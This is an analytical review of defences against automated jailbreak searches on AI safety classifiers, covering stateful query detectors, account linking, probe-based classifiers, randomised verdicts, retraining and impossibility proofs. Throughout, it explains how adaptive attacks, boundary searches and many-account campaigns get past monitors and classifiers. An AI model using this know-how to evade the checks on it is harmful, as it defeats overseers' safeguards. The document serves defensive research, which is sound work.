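Most research on detecting near-identical inputs comes from image recognition. A stateful detector records past queries and compares each new query with them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a detector that keeps a separate record for each account. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.

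For each new image *x*, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier images on the account, *x*₁ to *x*₅₀, and reports an attack if their average distance from *x* is below a threshold δ:

(1/50) × [*d*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *d*(*x*, *x*₅₀)] < δ.

The researchers chose δ so that the detector would wrongly report 0.1% of ordinary images. The provider closes the account after a detection.

They first tested two decision-only attacks that made no attempt to evade the detector, and both still succeeded every time. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections. NES, which estimates a gradient from random probes, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. That is one detection for every 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 earlier queries to make a comparison, so it caught practically every account at the first opportunity. The protection therefore depends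 on how hard it is for an attacker to get hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who alter each image to hide its resemblance to the others. The most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time and reduced the number of detections to 97. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly would have made only 12, so the choice of similarity measure can change the number of detections eightfold.

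#### One record for all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a determined attacker can always get more accounts, so its detector keeps a single record for the whole service. The detector rounds an image's pixel values and converts every fixed-length run of consecutive values into a hash, a number from which nobody can practically recover the pixels. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, the service rejects the query.

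A small colour image with 3,072 values has 3,053 runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs, so on average it replaces about 0.3 of the 50 stored hashes. Two unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes.

In tests of five attacks on four image-recognition tasks, Blacklight detected every run. Detection took an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks, and between 19 and 48 for the Boundary Attack. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images were falsely flagged. When the service rejected the detected queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

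Li and colleagues also compared Blacklight with the earlier detector, assuming that the attacker continues on a new account after each ban. These are the results for the three decision-only attacks on small colour images.

| Attack | Queries detected, separate records | Attack success, separate records | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, decision-only version | 1.3% | 85% | 98.4% | 0% |
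| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 82% | 68.8% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The earlier detector clears its record after each detection and must collect another 50 queries before the next, so it can detect at most about 2% of queries.

Neither method detects an attack that needs no search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their detector does not work against attacks transferred from a surrogate model, or against an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. Their classifier was wrong 8% of the time, so that attacker would need to try only about 13 unrelated images to find one. Someone who tries unrelated jailbreaks at random, like FAR.AI's testers, would also give a similarity detector less to compare, although the failed attempts would still raise flags.

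### The 2023 adaptive attacks

Blacklight's developers tested it against several countermeasures. When they added noise to the queries or transformed the images, for example, it still detected every attack that succeeded. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later tested four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the detector with separate records. It used an adaptive attack that works out from a defence's reactions which queries the defence treats as too similar. This attack raised the success rate against Blacklight above the earlier 0%.

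Feng, Fawaz and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks. The best of the modified attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four defences, on several sets of images and with query budgets they consider practical. Without the method, the success rate against the strongest defence had been close to zero. The defences were active throughout and could reject queries or ban accounts at any stage. The researchers also modified the defences in response, but the success rate remained high.

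A test with fixed countermeasures can therefore badly overstate how well a monitor works. A realistic test needs an attacker who suspects there is a monitor and uses part of the query budget to study it. The same presumably applies to batch-level monitoring for language models, where a rejection or ban gives the attacker another yes-or-no answer to learn from.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest making that answer less informative by closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. In one version of a delayed ban, the attacker gets at most 10% more queries per account, but the search continues in the meantime. Blacklight instead blocks each detected query immediately, but the attacker can see the block.

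### Why prompts are harder to compare

Both image detectors depend on ordinary users rarely sending two nearly identical images, but ordinary users of a language model often send nearly identical prompts. A company using a language model to sort its email might send the same two pages of instructions 100,000 times a day, each time with a different message at the end. A direct copy of Blacklight would reject almost all of these prompts.

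Combining the two signals should work better. The email program produces many similar prompts with hardly any flags, while a search near the decision boundary produces many similar prompts, some flagged and others allowed despite being almost the same. The provider can also see the classifier's scores, which it hides from the attacker, and could check whether an account's queries keep scoring close to the threshold. These ideas follow from how the searches work, but they would need testing against attackers who know about them.

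Any similarity detector must also balance missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. The paper notes that developers usually choose the measure and its threshold by hand, based on what seems to work.

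The false-alarm rate a service can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. If 0.1% of legitimate queries trigger a false alarm, independently of each other, then 63% of innocent accounts would trigger at least one within 1,000 queries, which is too many accounts to close. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Rejecting single queries, as Blacklight does, harms innocent users less, because they lose only one answer in 1,000 on average.

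Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well batch-level monitoring detects a boundary search in language-model traffic, though providers may have measured this privately. The closest published work, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), deals with a different threat, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into small, innocent-looking questions and asks them separately. Brown and colleagues built two sets of tasks that leading models consistently refuse and weaker open-weights models find too difficult. They found that splitting up the tasks was an effective way to get help, and they describe stateful defences as a promising countermeasure.

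A monitor that does well on their benchmark might still miss a boundary search, and the reverse is just as possible. The benchmark's innocent-looking questions raise few flags and need not resemble one another, so the monitor has to infer their combined purpose. A boundary search is much easier to notice, but only if the provider can see enough of its queries together.

### Linking the accounts

The best public evidence on how hard it is to connect an attacker's accounts comes from model distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but a competitor can use the same method to copy a rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.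 That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not stand out for a business customer.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing would also weaken a monitor that relies on the share of flagged queries, because the other customers' requests lower that share.

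Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at synchronized times. Other companies that had seen the same activity on their own services confirmed some of the findings. Most of this evidence doesn't depend on the content of the prompts, so a provider could also use it to detect a jailbreak search.

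The post also lists Anthropic's countermeasures. The company has built classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting for distillation traffic, along with tools for finding coordinated accounts. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The post doesn't include detection or false-positive rates, so an outsider can't judge how well these measures work.

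Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues conclude in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that batch-level defences probably detect distillation only in hindsight. They think the main obstacle to real-time detection is the use of many accounts in different locations. They compare distillation to Boundary Point Jailbreaking and argue that good batch-level defences would help against both. Their experiments tested other kinds of defence, so this part of the paper is a judgement based on what companies have made public.

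Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the campaign reached more than 13 million exchanges, about 20 times as many as AISI's search against Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed. A monitor that took as long to detect a jailbreak search would be too late to stop it.

#### Why a jailbreak search is easier to spot

Detecting a jailbreak search is probably easier than the comparison with distillation makes it look. A single distillation prompt can be harmless. Anthropic's example prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, and it becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A jailbreak search can't avoid raising flags, so the provider can often act on each account without linking it to the others.

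If an attacker sent 660,000 queries at the distillers' average of 670 per account, the search would take about 990 accounts. If the classifier flagged half of the queries, each account would collect about 330 flags. A limit of 50 flags per account would raise the number of accounts needed to 6,600. A limit of ten would raise it to 33,000, more than the three companies together used for 16 million exchanges. A rate limit would slow each account but would not reduce the number of queries a large group of accounts could send.

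The provider might also notice the search from the total number of flags, without connecting any accounts. If a service receives 10 billion legitimate queries a month and the classifier flags 0.05% of them, that makes about 333,000 flags every two days. A search that added 330,000 in two days would roughly double the total. Spread over a month, the same search would add less than 7%, which an operator could mistake for ordinary variation. But the slower search would also give the provider more time to change the classifier.

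### Late detection and missing records

Late detection helps more against a jailbreak than against distillation, because a jailbreak stops working once the provider blocks it, while answers that a competitor has already copied remain useful after the provider closes the accounts. A provider that discovers a search a week late can still study the attack in its records, retrain the classifier and look for anyone else who has used the same text, but it can't take back the harmful answers from that week. Davies and colleagues recommend analysing traffic in real time and afterwards, using several kinds of evidence, and designing the system on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

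Detecting a search depends on keeping records. If a provider has promised a customer not to keep prompts, it can't compare them with later ones or review them after an incident. It could still count the flags on that customer's account, because that doesn't require storing the text. For such customers, the provider would have to rely more on real-time limits and on knowing who they are.

A provider that does keep records may not need to keep them for long. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that if their detector kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker with one account would need over a year to alter a single image while avoiding all 97 detections. Li and colleagues assumed that Blacklight deletes its fingerprints every day and that the attacker stops at each rejection until the next deletion. The fastest attack then took an average of 1,092 days. Both estimates are for images and predate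 the adaptive attacks of 2023, so they probably overstate the delay, but they suggest that even short-lived records can slow a search considerably.

Short retention also limits the harm to privacy. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that storing users' queries longer than necessary creates risks, which is one reason their detector keeps 256 numbers instead of the image. Blacklight's hashes reveal less. A million of its fingerprints take up only about 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues adapted them to images from similar fingerprints used to find plagiarism and spam in text.

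For prompts, detection conflicts with privacy. Hashes of short runs of words can match copied passages but miss paraphrases. A numerical summary of a prompt's meaning can catch paraphrases but holds more information about what the user wrote. When automated monitoring is inconclusive, someone may have to read the conversations, which would intrude most on the biologists and security researchers whose legitimate work raises the most flags.

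## Can the classifier itself be made harder to search?

Monitoring works only if the provider sees enough of a search to recognise it. A provider can also change the classifier so that an attack takes longer to find or the attacker learns less from each query. Anthropic tested one redesign with human attackers and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026.

### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

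The redesign began with the exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. A request split into fragments across a long prompt can look harmless, but it often becomes recognisable once the main model starts to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions at that level against the older pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work each, while only one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

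To offset the exchange classifier's extra compute, the next version used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, which decided whether to block it. False alarms at the first stage only led to a second check, so the system could tolerate many of them. The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-stage system averages about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, and the final system used 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier.

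The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While the main model writes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

*zₜ* = *w* · *aₜ* + *b*,

where *aₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *z* is high for harmful content. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no cost. On a 27-billion-parameter open model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

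Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange at every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence. The researchers weighted each token's error in proportion to *e* to the power of *z*, so training focuses on the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful and gives little weight to a harmless opening. They also averaged *z* over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger a block.

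When the probe is suspicious, a larger external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the limit were 0 and the probe scored an exchange 2, the external classifier would have to score it below about −2.4 for the exchange to pass. Combining the two helps most when they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other.

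| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The evidence for the compute saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade, 198,000 queries would turn up no more than one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the older pair's higher rate, that would happen about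 12% of the time. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

### Which improvements affect an automated search

Reducing the compute a classifier needs doesn't change the attacker's task. The low refusal rate matters more, because it lets the provider close accounts after fewer flags. The first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, a provider could cut the number of flags it tolerates per account from 100 to 13 without closing ordinary accounts any sooner. In the earlier worked budget, that change alone would raise the cost of a 660,000-query search from $16,830 to about $127,000.

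The probe should make transfer harder because it reads the activations of a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. A surrogate would have to imitate both those activations and the external classifier. But an attacker who queries the real system still gets a verdict on each query, and can use those verdicts to search against the combined system without knowing what it contains.

The 1,736 hours measure what people could find within a bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested AISI's automated search, BPJ, on three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past Anthropic's most recently deployed exchange classifier.

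Disguising a request usually makes the model worse at answering it, which provides some secondary protection, but that test showed this protection is weaker against BPJ. Two of the disguises that defeated the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, but BPJ reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

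### Returning less information

Restricting scores and token probabilities removes the easiest signal to search with, but users can always tell the classifier's verdict from whether they received an answer. Davies and colleagues needed only that verdict for BPJ.

Some refusals include a policy category, but this gives an attacker little information because someone searching within biology will see "bio" on almost every flag. The point at which a classifier cuts off an answer is more informative, since it shows roughly which passage caused the block. A provider could hide this by withholding each answer until the classifier has checked all of it, but every user would then have to wait.

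### Random verdicts

A provider could make the verdicts themselves less reliable. Suppose the service reverses each verdict with probability ε. If the classifier would flag a share *p* of the requests sent with some candidate phrasing, the attacker now sees

*p*′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

The gap between two candidates' flag rates shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. The number of queries needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so when the flag rates are near 50%, the search takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many queries.

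| Verdicts reversed | Queries needed, relative to no reversals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times |
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

With 20% of verdicts reversed, an attacker needs about 27,200 queries per candidate, instead of 9,800, to tell a 50% flag rate from a 52% one. A search of 660,000 queries would grow to 1.8 million, and its query fees would rise from $330 to about $920. This increase of about 2.8 times is an estimate for searches that compare averages. A search that would otherwise get a full bit from each verdict, such as the binary search for a threshold, would need at least about 3.6 times as many queries, according to information theory.

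The classifier would refuse one harmless question in five, compared with one in 2,000 under Anthropic's final system. It would also let through one openly harmful request in five, so an attacker could skip the search and ask five times.

Reversing only the "allowed" verdicts would avoid that problem but slow the search less. If the service blocks 20% of what the classifier would allow, comparing 50% with 52% takes about 1.5 times as many queries, and users still lose a fifth of the answers they would otherwise get.

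Another option is to draw a new threshold for each query, say anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Ordinary questions are unaffected because they score far below 0.6. Within the range, however, the chance of a flag rises steadily with the score, so an attacker who repeats queries can recover some of the score that the provider was trying to hide. A fixed threshold of 0.7 always flags texts that score 0.75 and 0.72, while the random one flags them 75% and 60% of the time. About 150 queries on each text would usually show which one scores lower.

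### Retraining on discovered attacks

Retraining moves the boundary instead of only blurring it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a provider could gain from a single example of each new attack. For each of six known jailbreak strategies, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of one example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained an open-weights input classifier on these imitations, adjusting its threshold so that it refused no more than before.

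The success rate of further attacks fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions of them. After retraining, the average success rate was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them. The models are now old, and the experiment assumed that the provider would recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues also point out that a quick patch is little help if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

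*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process used on live traffic, in a guardrail sold by the security firm Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, discards many that the current classifier already handles, and retrains. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

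For requests that facilitate gambling, retraining raised the share of harmful test cases the classifier caught from 43% to 99% and lowered the share of harmless ones it blocked from 18% to 1.5%. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only single exchanges. The system requires human confirmation because an attacker might otherwise feed it misleading examples and damage the next version.

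Both experiments measured attacks that the provider had already seen, or close variants of them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker improve too, repeatedly retraining a guardrail against a growing collection of attack strategies. Later guardrails resisted earlier attacks better. The success rate of attack families excluded from training also fell, from 54% to 26%, so some of the learning carried over to new attacks. With a collection that did not keep growing, the rate fell only to 49%. About a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked on the final guardrail, which is a high rate when an attacker has time to retry.

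*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues generally for updating defences, because an attacker learns from every exchange with a fixed defence, which learns nothing from the attacker. None of these experiments measured how far an update sets back a search already under way. The new classifier will give the same output as the old one on most inputs, so the attacker may keep much of the progress.

In a simple model, the attacker sends *r* queries a day and each daily update destroys a share *f* of the accumulated progress. Progress then levels off at the equivalent of *r*/*f* queries, so a search that needs 660,000 queries can finish only if *r*/*f* is larger than that. At ten queries a minute, *r* is 14,400, and an update that destroys just 2.2% of the progress is enough to keep the search from ever finishing. At 278 queries a minute, the lowest average rate if the search against GPT-5's classifier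 took two days, each update would have to destroy 61%. Retraining therefore works much better when combined with a limit on the query rate.

The model also depends on the provider retraining on data relevant to the search. Sangfor's 16 hours start when somebody confirms the threat, so they may never start if nobody notices the search.

### Defences that looked strong until attackers adapted

A change meant to make searching harder has to work against an attacker who knows about it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence, drawing on gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded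 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Attacks on one defence, which trained the model to resist injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test and 96% of the time when adapted to the defence.

Four of the defences were separate classifiers that look for prompt injection. Automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either.

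The attacker in those four tests saw the classifier's verdict and its confidence score, though a hosted service would normally hide the score. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plentiful computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. A provider that mainly wants to stop novices might reasonably accept a weaker defence, and the researchers consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results refute the claims of near-zero success but don't establish how many resources an attacker would need.

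The paper concludes that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that strong attempts to break the defence failed. Those attempts require attackers who know the design, have a large budget and include human experts. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

By this standard, the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final system are better evidence than its scores on stored exchanges, because the testers could react to what they saw. The results from *Rapid Response* and Sangfor are weaker evidence, since both used attacks that were set before the test. The 2.8-fold figure for random verdicts was calculated for one kind of search, and an attacker who expected the noise might find a search method that is less affected by it.

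### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that a perfect classifier is impossible in principle if attackers keep adapting. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports his result as a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument follows a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

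1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Imagine a checker that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. Write a program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
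4. This program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If *n* is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever output a prompt, it would be a short program that outputs *x*, and the statement it had just verified would be false.
5. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, although the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

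Vassilev's final conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a safety classifier can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a classifier that blocked everything would be useless, but no prompt would get past it, even though the theorem would still apply to its checker.

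Another problem with the program in step 3 is that it must correctly identify every forbidden prompt up to a given length, which would require a perfect classifier.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. This limit makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a list could in principle contain them all, though it would be far too long to compile or store.

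Two papers from November 2026 state more carefully which guardrails are logically impossible. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), if a model can produce any string, an exact guard on its outputs exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable, meaning that a program can always correctly determine whether a string belongs to it. A list of banned phrasings is decidable, but other policies may not be. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide whether to run a program. It proves that when danger is defined by what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A provider could still block every dangerous program by accepting those false positives.

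None of these proofs closely fits learned classifiers, which don't check proofs and which give every input a verdict, right or wrong, by comparing a score with a threshold. The policy is also vague, because whether an answer gives meaningful help with a weapon is a matter of judgement. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it.

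Vassilev's conclusion is probably still true of any classifier people would want to use. By 2025, AISI had broken every system it had tested, which is better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

Even a valid proof that a successful prompt exists would not establish the cost of finding it. If one variant in a trillion got past a classifier, blind sampling would take a trillion queries on average, or $500 million at a twentieth of a cent each. A guided search such as BPJ may cost far less, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

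Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding adversarial prompts. He recommends constantly searching for new ones and updating the guardrails against them. Help Net Security quotes him describing the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".
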